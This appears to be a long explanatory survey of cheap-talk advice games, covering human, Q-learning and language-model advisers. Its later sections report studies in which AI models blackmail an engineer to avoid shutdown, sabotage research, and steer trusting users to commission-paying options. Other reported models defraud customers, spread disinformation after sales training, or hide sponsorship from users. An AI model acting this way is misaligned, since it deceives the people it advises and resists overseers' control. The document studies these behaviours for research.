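Cai and Wang had 32 people play 31 rounds at a bias of 4 and found no sign that over-communication fades with experience, which suggests it is not only a beginner's mistake. Advisers averaged 39.7 points in the first five rounds and 42.5 in the last six, still well above the 29.5 expected under babbling. Principals' average fell from 67.8 to 61.6, so they were not learning to protect themselves.

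In a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, some communication that no equilibrium allows continued into the last five of 40 rounds. In one of the games, advisers in a particular state still got their preferred action every time, because advisers in another state imitated them too rarely to make principals suspicious.

Other experiments suggest that experience makes advisers less truthful. When Minozzi and Woon gave principals two advisers, the advisers exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. Blume, Lai and Lim report that learning moved behavior towards equilibrium in Battaglini and Makarov's games with several principals. Chung and Harbaugh's equally paid advisers falsely recommended B much more often once they discovered, after some time, that doing so could earn them more. Hsieh and Wang estimated that the share of level-1 advisers fell from 39 to 25 per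 cent when the same people moved from a five-state game to a three-state game, with more of them reaching level 2. The second game was simpler, though, so practice may not be the reason.

Not every group starts out honest. *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* reports an experiment in which participants gave poor information even when it earned them nothing extra, and the market for information collapsed. Those who deceived others tended to be envious or to care little about other people's payoffs.

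Some advisers lie much more often than others, so honest advisers risk being replaced wherever earnings decide who keeps advising. Of Chung and Harbaugh's 40 advisers, eight lied in less than 20 per cent of the cases where lying should have paid, and seven lied in at least 80 per cent. A 10 per cent higher lying rate was associated with about $0.40 more in earnings, compared with average earnings of $22. The frequent liars earned more partly because the honest advisers gave clients a reason to believe recommendations.

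## Advisers trained by reward

People bring a habit of honesty and some ability to reason about each other to these games, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm starts with neither. It tries messages, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually sends more of those that earned high rewards. Experiments with such algorithms show what an adviser learns to say when reward alone shapes its messages.

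### Early experiments with neural networks

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network had private values for the items. The two took turns proposing a division, and in some versions they could also exchange strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning.

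When the networks could exchange only symbols, those rewarded for their own share mostly repeated a single symbol. They reached 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77 per cent without communication. Networks rewarded for the joint total reached 99 per cent with symbols and 95 per cent without.

Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, though even the cooperative networks gained only four percentage points from communicating. They also cited Crawford and Sobel as finding that communication should disappear once interests diverge by a finite amount. That overstates the 1982 result, since some communication is possible in the uniform-quadratic case at any bias below 1/4.

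Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, could not reproduce the earlier cheap-talk result. They used a game closer to Crawford and Sobel's, in which the state is a point on a circle and the adviser's preferred point is a fixed angle away from the principal's. Their networks learned to communicate when interests partly conflicted, but communicated less as the angle grew and hardly at all at 120 degrees or more. The networks generally kept changing their strategies instead of settling on one.

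### How Q-learning works

Two later studies replaced the neural networks with Q-learning, a method simple enough to analyse mathematically. The adviser keeps a table with one score for every combination of state and message. Each round has four steps:

1. The adviser sees the state and looks up the scores of the messages it could send.
2. It picks a message at random, with higher-scoring messages more likely.
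3. The principal makes a decision, and the adviser receives its payoff.
4. The adviser moves the score of the message it sent slightly towards that payoff and leaves all other scores alone.

The last step follows the formula

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff,

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.05, the old score is −0.10 and the payoff is −0.02, the new score is −0.096.

A setting called the temperature controls how much the adviser experiments. It starts high, so the adviser picks messages almost at random, and falls during training until the adviser nearly always picks the message with the highest score. The table holds no information about what the principal wants or what a message means, and the adviser's bias affects what it learns only through the payoffs.

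### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) made both the adviser and the principal Q-learners. The state was equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The adviser had six messages, and the principal chose among 11 decisions from 0 to 1. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Neither learner remembered earlier rounds, so reputation had no effect. Both learners experimented less and less over a few hundred thousand rounds or more, then kept to what they had learned.

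The table applies the squared-error losses of the earlier sections to this game and gives the most informative equilibrium at each bias.

| Bias | Groups of states that the adviser can tell apart | Principal's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every state | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
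| Above 0.3 | None (babbling) | 0.117 |

The learners nearly always reached an equilibrium, and they conveyed less as the bias rose. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. At 0.175, for instance, the best equilibrium separates the two lowest states from the rest, and the second best separates only state 0. The learners, each just a table of scores, thus behaved roughly as economists had predicted by assuming full rationality, without the over-communication seen in people.

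The learners did worse than the best equilibrium when the bias was small. Full revelation is an equilibrium at any bias up to 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By about 0.05 they had dropped to the three groups in the second row of the table, although both sides would have gained from sharing more information. Training may therefore fail to produce honest advice even when the bias is small enough to allow it. When the learners experimented for longer, the outcomes came closer to the best equilibrium.

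Condorelli and Furlan got similar results with different numbers of states, messages and decisions, and with other loss functions. The one exception was that when low states were more likely than high ones, the principal sometimes did worse than it would have by ignoring every message, and the adviser did better. This cannot happen in any equilibrium if the principal responds correctly. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that it happens because the principal sometimes has several equally good decisions.

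### When the principal keeps up with the adviser

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the adviser learns. The example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose software suggests prices to hosts. The principal knows how the adviser currently uses each message and always makes the best decision given that knowledge. The principal doesn't try to influence what the adviser learns, just as a single host couldn't retrain the platform's software.

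Suppose first that there is no bias. If the adviser starts out babbling, the principal chooses 1/2 whatever it hears. By chance, the adviser will at some point send one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in others, and the principal's response to that message will move slightly towards 0.2. Sending the message then earns the adviser more reward in state 0.2 and nearby states, so it sends the message more often there, and the response moves further. In distant states the message earns it less reward, so it stops sending the message there. The message comes to indicate a state near 0.2, although nobody planned for it to have that meaning.

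The same process eliminates most other uninformative languages. With small amounts of experimentation, a language can last only if it meets three conditions:

- The states that share a message form an unbroken run.
- The middle state has a message of its own. When the adviser sends a message only in random experiments, the message carries no news and the principal responds with about 1/2. That is exactly right for the middle state, so the adviser learns to use the message there.
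- Neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. Otherwise the adviser would do better, in a state at the edge of the larger group, to send the smaller group's message.

With 21 evenly spaced states, the least informative language that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. It reduces the principal's expected squared error from 0.0917 without advice to 0.0018, which is 98 per cent of the possible gain. Calvano and colleagues prove that the adviser achieves at least this share whenever learning settles, and that the minimum approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the adviser achieved between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent.

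Training never produced full revelation, even in runs that started with it, because the adviser experiments. Suppose that it sends a random message 10 per cent of the time and otherwise reports the state. When the principal hears "0.2", it allows for the chance that the message is random and chooses 0.23. If the adviser had said "0.15", the principal would have chosen 0.185, which is closer to 0.2. The adviser therefore learns to report states as further from the middle than they are, although it wants exactly what the principal wants. It then sends the same message for different extreme states, and this can persist after the experimentation has almost stopped. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always avoided this in the simulations.

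### A language that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that an adviser cannot settle on any equilibrium if its bias is larger than half the gap between neighbouring states. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025. Because learning can settle only near an equilibrium, the adviser's language must keep changing.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the changes followed a regular pattern. Above a cutoff, the adviser sent the same message in many states, much as it does in the top interval of a Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. Below the cutoff, it almost revealed the state, but the messages kept rotating. At a bias of 0.1, the rotation works like this:

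1. Suppose that each low state has its own message. In state 0.2 the adviser wants a decision of 0.3, so a message that belongs to a higher state earns more, and the adviser switches to it.
2. The principal notices that this message now covers a lower state too and responds with a lower decision.
3. The same happens in the other low states. In the lowest state the adviser also moves up, and no lower state exists whose adviser would take over the message it leaves behind.
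4. The adviser now sends the abandoned message only in random experiments. Since these are equally likely in every state, the principal responds with about 0.5.
5. In a state just below the middle, such as 0.4, the adviser wants 0.5. It adopts the abandoned message and so escapes the lower states that had begun to share its old one.
6. The message now indicates a state near 0.4. In lower states the adviser starts to copy it, and another message at the bottom falls out of use.

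In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, both the adviser and the principal always did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

Both gain because the principal reinterprets each message as soon as the adviser changes how it uses it. The adviser is always trying to exaggerate, but at any moment most low states still have nearly distinct messages, so the principal can work out roughly what the state is. As in the earlier models, the adviser's average loss equals the principal's plus b², so anything that makes the principal's decisions more accurate helps the adviser by the same amount.

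A fully rational adviser could not sustain this, because it would foresee the principal's correction. The Q-learner only makes small changes that have been rewarded in the past, and this limited foresight partly substitutes for a commitment. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform whose interests differ from its users' may profit from leaving the advice to such an algorithm, even if the platform could calculate the best equilibrium itself.

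Slow cooling helped an unbiased adviser find full revelation but lowered a biased adviser's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether the adviser is biased therefore cannot choose a cooling speed that is best in both cases.

### Why one study found equilibrium and the other found cycles

The two studies differ in how the principal behaves and in whether experimentation ends. In Condorelli and Furlan's study, the principal learns by trial and error, no faster than the adviser. As experimentation fades, the adviser stops sending some messages, and the principal keeps the last response it learned to each. Condorelli and Furlan found that these responses gave the adviser no reason to send those messages again, so an equilibrium could last.

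In Calvano and colleagues' model, the adviser never entirely stops experimenting, and the principal always takes this into account. An unused message therefore always leads to a decision of about 1/2, which is attractive to the adviser in states just below the middle. The studies also used different numbers of states and decisions, so comparing them directly cannot show how much each difference matters.

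Calvano and colleagues found that their results also hold if the principal learns by experience, as long as it learns faster than the adviser. They conjecture that with a slower principal, the adviser would overcorrect for responses that had already changed, and communication might collapse into babbling.

Sometimes the principal doesn't adapt during training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training one language model to persuade another whose parameters stay fixed. The first model's reward is its persuasion gain, meaning how much better it does than if the other model had acted on its initial beliefs. This reward doesn't depend on whether the message is true.

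In the uniform-quadratic case, an adviser trained against a fixed principal that takes every number at face value would learn to report the state plus the bias. This constant exaggeration cannot last in the cheap-talk game, but here the adviser would keep exaggerating until someone retrained it.

### Whether equilibrium is a limit on learning

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, draws a stronger conclusion from Crawford and Sobel's theorem. The theorem allows at most three intervals at a bias of 0.05, and he calls this "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". He argues that a wider channel or a larger network would not help, because an informative language that isn't an equilibrium "will not survive training".

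This is right when training converges to an equilibrium, where the limit on the number of intervals applies to neural networks as much as to people. Condorelli and Furlan's learners are an example. At a bias of 0.05 they conveyed only three groups of states, although the gaps between the six states would have allowed full revelation.

The theorem restricts only the languages on which a learner can settle, so it doesn't limit how informative advice is on average when training keeps cycling through languages. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, no language lasts long, as Garrido-Merchán predicts, but each is replaced by another that is about as informative. Garrido-Merchán's monograph also covers impossibility results showing that learners who know only their own payoffs cannot be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so it is risky to assume that all training ends in one.

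The limit also requires that the adviser's reward depend only on the state and the principal's decision. Garrido-Merchán lists three ways to get more informative communication: bringing the rewards closer together, making messages reduce the adviser's reward, and letting one side make binding commitments. If an adviser is trained partly on honesty, its reward also depends on what it says, so Crawford and Sobel's number of intervals no longer limits what it can convey.

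Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with a small penalty of this kind. They gave each message a natural meaning and either slightly reduced the adviser's reward when it departed from that meaning or assumed that some principals took messages literally. The general patterns stayed the same, but the adviser now tended to use messages in their natural sense.

### Training language models for honesty

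Developers can add such a cost when they train a language model, but nobody usually pays or fines the model for its answers after training ends. Unlike a fine that an adviser expects to pay, a training reward can influence later advice only through the habits it has left in the model. The practical question is therefore whether a model rewarded for honesty in some situations is also honest in situations the reward didn't cover.

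OpenAI's "confessions" method, from December 2025, rewards a model for reporting honestly, separately from its reward for the task. In cheap-talk terms, separating the rewards removes the bias from the report but leaves it in the main answer. Suppose the state is 0.5 and a model with a bias of 0.12 answers "0.62". If its task reward depends only on that answer, the model loses nothing by then reporting that the true figure is 0.5, and it gains the reward for honesty.

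The separation would break down if the task reward depended on what users did after reading the report. The report would lead a user to choose 0.5 instead of 0.62, lowering the model's task reward by 0.0144, so the model would again have a reason to hide the exaggeration. The reward for honesty would then have to outweigh that loss. As with any penalty for lying, someone must also be able to judge whether a report is honest. Separate rewards therefore only add an incentive at first. They would count as changing the model's disposition only if it also reported honestly where no grader could check.

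In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far good behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. Earlier tests had placed AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often the copies blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such tests. The table gives the average rate across the three kinds of test. Developers measure text in tokens, which are pieces of words.

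| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Model declines to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with answers that discuss the model's values | 30 million | About 3% |
| Same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model behaved well in all the examples, so the fall from 15 to 3 per cent came from how it explained its choices. To produce these explanations, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training on its answers.

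In the advice examples, the user faces a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the model only gives advice. These examples were the most efficient and the least like the tests. Most of the benefit came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent.

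Unlike the advice examples, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A penalty that works only where the auditor looks would produce the same pattern. The advice examples seem to have changed something more general, since they affected how the model acted in situations they never showed.

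In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Similar gains from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But some of the change may be superficial, because trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

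These results support the view that training can change a model's dispositions, but the tests measured harmful actions, not the honesty of advice. The later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the direction they had already taken. Training an adviser to make sales would push it the opposite way, because reinforcement learning makes any small exaggeration that increases the reward more frequent. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace well-designed rewards, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage exploitation.

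## Language models playing the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the adviser in the uniform-quadratic Crawford–Sobel game and compared their messages with the equilibrium at each bias. The models revealed far more than an adviser does in equilibrium, but they usually did so by sending numbers that were too high.

### The experiment

In each round a model received the state ω to six decimal places, its bias b (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and a description of each side's goal. It had to send one short message without explanation. One version of the prompt gave only the rules, a second added an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. Each combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 random states.

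The first run tested four models that answer directly: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. An extension added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Further experiments brought the total to 39,569 messages.

A statistical program called a decoder stood in for the principal. When a message contained a number, the decoder used a fitted line to estimate the state from that number. It fitted the line to four-fifths of the messages that the same model had sent at the same bias and prompt, paired with the true states, then applied it to the remaining fifth. Its estimates therefore accounted for how each model tended to report the state.

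| Bias b | Normalised mutual information, models | Normalised mutual information, equilibrium | Adviser's loss if the principal learns the state | Adviser's loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

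The equilibrium columns refer to the equilibrium with the most intervals. As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias rose, but they stayed far more informative than in equilibrium. At b = 0.12, their score was more than four times the equilibrium score.

Even the score of 0.815 could come from almost exact advice. The measure sorts the states and the decoder's estimates into 20 bins, each 0.05 wide. If every estimate were 0.012 too high, about a quarter of them would fall into the wrong bin and the score would drop from 1 to about 0.82. The principal's squared error would be 0.00014, compared with 0.0352 in equilibrium.

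In the first run, informativeness was almost the same whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty. This measure doesn't capture truthfulness, which the honesty prompt may still have affected.

### One message in detail

Suppose the state is 0.40 and b is 0.12. Following the usual pattern, the model sends "0.52", the state plus its bias.

The message "0.52" is false as a report of the state, but it is fully informative, because a model that always adds 0.12 sends it only when the state is 0.40. The decoder has learned this offset, so it subtracts 0.12 and the principal chooses 0.40. The principal loses nothing, while the adviser, whose preferred action is 0.52, loses 0.12², or 0.0144. The adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, since a model that always reported the true state would have sent "0.40" and had the same loss. If the principal had taken the number at face value, as the level-1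 advisers in the laboratory games expect, the principal would have chosen 0.52 and the adviser would have lost nothing.

In the two-interval equilibrium, the adviser would say only that the state is above 0.26, and the principal would choose 0.63. The adviser would do slightly better that way in this state, with a loss of 0.0121, but its average equilibrium loss over all states is 0.0496, more than three times its loss when the principal can work out the state.

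### Can the models find the intervals?

None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium intervals without help. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told all eight models how many intervals the equilibrium has at each positive bias, but not where the boundaries are. They also ran a control with a number that was too high by two. At b = 0.12, for example, the control asked for four intervals, and the formula for the length of the first one gives

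(1 − 2 × 0.12 × 4 × 3) / 4 = −0.47,

so no such equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each model named an interval from the true equilibrium, with the range across the four biases.

| Model | Told the right number | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

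Some of the reasoning models matched the theoretical boundaries very closely. At b = 0.04, GPT-5.5's messages implied boundaries at 0.180 and 0.512, and the theoretical values are 0.18 and 0.51. The remaining boundary, at 0.01, could not be seen in the messages, but only about two of the 200 states were below it.

The control makes GPT-5.5's success harder to interpret. When given an impossible number of intervals, GPT-5.5 often sent labels that fitted that number, such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the equilibrium when it had the right number, or it may produce a division with however many intervals it is given. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the false number and gave the correct interval, so it must have had another way of finding the equilibrium.

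The models may have relied on memory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think it very likely that the training data contained the standard formula for the uniform-quadratic case. A less familiar version of the game would be a better test. Suppose the probability of a state is proportional to its value, so that a state near 0.8 is twice as likely as one near 0.4. At b = 0.12, the boundary in the two-interval equilibrium then moves from 0.26 to 0.37, but a model that only recalled the usual formula would still answer 0.26.

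Lack of understanding doesn't explain why the reasoning models avoided intervals when they had no hint. In a separate check, they correctly gave both the principal's preferred decision and their own in 41 of 45 cases. The other models did so in 39 of 60, and Llama-3.3-70B made most of the errors. The hint raised the adviser's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and made the messages less informative in 30.

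### Errors in the measurements

The decoder at first hid the difference between the reasoning models and the others because it looked for a single number to relate to the state, which works for "0.52" but not for "[0.26, 1]". Hasani Balyani and colleagues had fixed the method in advance, and it produced a confident but false classification of the models. They found the mistake by reading the intervals directly from the messages, without the decoder, and comparing them with the true ones.

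A different decoder would also have reversed the main finding. When the researchers tried one that relied only on software that compares the meanings of sentences, nearly exact messages looked like babbling, because such software doesn't recover the value of a number written as text.

The original method of counting intervals was also faulty. It added a penalty of about 5.3 for each interval, but the total squared variation across 200 states was only about 17, so it could never find more than two intervals. Even an adviser who revealed every state would appear to use two, which is the equilibrium number at b = 0.12. The extended study corrected the penalty and tested the new version on artificial advisers with known behaviour.

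### Why vagueness could not pay

A more basic problem is that the principal in this experiment had already learned how the adviser's messages corresponded to states, so consistent exaggeration could not mislead it. Hiding information would only increase the principal's error. Because the adviser's average loss equals the principal's average loss plus b², the adviser's best policy was to let the principal recover the state exactly.

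The model was therefore in much the same position as the committed adviser in Goltsman and colleagues' comparison, who reveals everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had nevertheless chosen cheap talk as their benchmark. They acknowledge that the equilibrium intervals are a "payoff trap" against such a principal, and that the experiment cannot show what models would do when being vague would earn them a higher payoff.

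Finding more information in a model's advice than the equilibrium allows is weak evidence of honesty, because a calculating adviser who knew about the decoder would also have revealed everything. But the prompt didn't mention the decoder, so the model might equally have expected the principal to believe its advice.

The adviser would have a reason to be vague only if the principal anticipated exaggeration and the adviser knew this. If each side kept adjusting to the other, the adviser's messages at ω = 0.40 and b = 0.12 would rise from 0.52 to 0.64, 0.76, 0.88 and 1. Once they reached the top of the scale, a vague statement might serve the adviser better than another precise one.

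### Principals who can doubt the advice

Some experiments use a second language model as the principal. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had models act as job applicants, patients claiming on insurance and used-car sellers. The adviser knew 12 or 24 facts and chose which to mention. The principal could check a few of the verifiable facts, at some loss to its own payoff, before estimating all 12 or 24. The adviser's payoff fell with each claim it made, and fell further if a check exposed a lie.

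When Mahmud and colleagues removed the checks and the costs, turning the game into cheap talk, the adviser's false claims increased sharply and the principal's estimates were least accurate. When the principal automatically saw the truth about any fact the adviser mentioned, the adviser mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. This comparison used only one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as adviser and GPT-5-mini as principal, but it does show a principal losing information when it hasn't learned the adviser's code in advance.

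The models also responded very differently to the same stated payoffs. GPT-4.1-mini, the only non-reasoning model of the five in the tournament, scored zero for false claims but omitted more than half of the facts, weighted by their importance to the adviser. Its average payoff as an adviser was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the two best. It may have been reluctant to lie, or may not have seen what it could gain by lying.

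In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) used a simpler game with two restaurants. A consultant knows which one a tourist would prefer, but the other pays the consultant a 20 per cent commission. When the tourist fully trusted the consultant and both could see past consultations, three of the four models steered the tourist to the wrong restaurant in most trials without being told to scheme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85 per cent of trials.

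A conflict of interest makes advice less informative here than in the number game because the adviser cannot shift its answer by a small amount. A principal can correct a report of "0.52" by subtracting 0.12, but if a consultant always recommends the restaurant that pays her, the tourist learns nothing from her recommendation. Pham also set the tourist's level of trust in advance, so the game is a better measure of the adviser's willingness to mislead a trusting principal than of how much a wary one would learn.

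More capable models may mislead more often. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), 18 models played games in which they chose an action and then described their choice to the other player. Models that reasoned better misdescribed their choice more often. The messages were about the model's own decision, not a fact about the world as in the Crawford–Sobel game, but the result is still a reason not to assume that over-communication will persist as models improve.

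### Payoffs that the model may not care about

All these experiments specify the model's payoff in the prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that assigning an objective to a role doesn't make it the model's own. He compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The reader may deceive listeners, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script.

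In the Crawford–Sobel prompts, the state and the bias appear next to a formula that combines them, and one version states that the model wants a decision close to ω + b. A model could compute that sum and send "0.52" without trying to influence anyone. Because the prompt asks only for a message, "0.52" may be a recommendation rather than a report of the state, in which case it accurately expresses what the adviser wants and isn't a lie. Asking the model to complete the sentence "The state is" would remove this ambiguity.

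Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a false answer depends on what the speaker gains from it. Suppose a model plays a stock trader who would lose the profit from an illegal trade by admitting to it. Falsely denying the trade protects the profit, while falsely admitting to one gains nothing, so a model that makes both errors equally often is just unreliable. In his experiments on two families of models, false answers sometimes arose without any such motive, but in other cases what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

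The same check would work in the Crawford–Sobel game. The experimenter could tell the model that the principal already sees the state, so no message can change the decision. If the model still sent "0.52", it would probably be filling in a formula. If it switched to "0.40", that would suggest it had exaggerated earlier to influence the principal.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that nine models broke publicly announced intentions in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. But the models hadn't made these announcements themselves. The prompt told each model that it had announced an action, then asked what it would do and instructed it to maximise its outcome.

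In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulation about gathering resources, presenting their goals as a story without mentioning deception or strategy. The researchers classed 28.65 per cent of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, and 21.65 per cent when they were competing. In cheap-talk theory, agents with shared interests have no reason to mislead each other. Since the aligned agents still sent messages classed as deceptive, such messages alone are poor evidence that a model is pursuing a conflicting payoff.

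This criticism matters less for predicting how a deployed adviser will behave, because a company can also put its objective in a prompt. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested such objectives in markets where only the expert knows which service the customer needs, as with car repairs. Models acting as self-interested experts consistently tried to defraud customers, but did so less when their objective included the customers' welfare.

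Erlei also let people with real money at stake play the customers, and let human experts delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective. When customers could see the objective, experts who had chosen one that took customers' interests into account won most of the business, and the market became much more efficient. The efficiency gains disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective. The objectives changed how the models treated customers, whether or not the models cared about them.

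### Giving the adviser a bias through training

A model can get an incentive from its training rather than its prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, with explicit instructions to remain truthful. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales still came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. But nobody knows the bias of a model trained for sales, so its messages cannot be compared with a Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

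A more precise experiment would combine this kind of training with a bias of known size. Researchers could reward an adviser according to −(a − ω − b)², using a method like the one in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. That method keeps the principal fixed, but here researchers would need to keep updating it so that a constant exaggeration stopped working. They could also make some states more likely than others, so that the textbook formula would not apply, and require messages to begin "The state is", so that each would be clearly true or false.

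If an adviser revealed more than the best equilibrium allows, that alone wouldn't show why it shared what it knew. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did so while constantly trying to exaggerate. An honest adviser would keep reporting 0.40 when ω = 0.40, even after the principal had begun to adjust its reports downward and a higher number would have earned it more.

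## Chatbots told to favour a sponsor

In the Crawford–Sobel experiments, the prompt gave the model a bias and everyone knew its size. On a booking site, the operator may instruct the chatbot to favour companies that pay a commission. These instructions go in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally can't see, so a shopper who asks for a flight doesn't know the size of any bias and may not know there is one.

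Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, put 23 models from seven families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama) in this position. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site and had to suggest one of two flights from New York to Mumbai. The sponsoring airline charged $1,200 to $1,500, while the other charged $500 to $699 for a similar schedule.

The system prompt asked the model to favour the sponsors, but left it free to recommend the cheaper flight. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in every trial, so a model's opinion of particular airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

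Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Claude's figure is an average of its results with and without extended thinking. It never recommended the sponsored flight with extended thinking, so it must have done so about 56 per cent of the time without it.

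A user who learned that the site had sponsors still wouldn't know how far to discount its advice. Although all the models had the same instructions, the right discount would also depend on which model the site used and how much reasoning the site allowed.

### Wealth matters more than commission

The prompts also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 per cent of the time to well-off customers and 48.6 per cent to poorer ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

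To see what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues told them the customer's wealth w and the site's commission rate r, and fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂,

where c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight and c₂ the sponsor's price. The β term measures concern for the customer. It assumes that a given price difference matters 500 times as much to someone with $400 as to someone with $200,000. The γ term measures concern for the site's income. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

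Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. When the site earned a 10 per cent commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10 per cent of customers with $500 and 88 per cent of those with $200,000. Changing the commission from 1 to 20 per cent made almost no difference.

Some of the gap between rich and poor customers may therefore reflect concern for the customer, since overpaying hurts a rich person less. But rich customers gain nothing from the more expensive flight either. The weak response to commission also departs from the cheap-talk models, in which a larger commission gives the adviser a larger bias. These chatbots seem to respond to being asked to favour a sponsor, whatever the sponsor pays, so users would learn little about the bias from being told the commission rate.

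### True statements and missing facts

In a second test, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge how the models described the alternative, and it found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers.

The models misled customers in other ways. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an even-handed adviser would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 96 per cent of the cases where it mentioned the flight, and Claude 4.5 Opus in almost none. The table shows how often five models left out important facts when they mentioned the sponsored flight. The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings.

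| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first test) | Did not disclose the sponsorship (second test) | Left out the price (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 0–49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0–9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0% |

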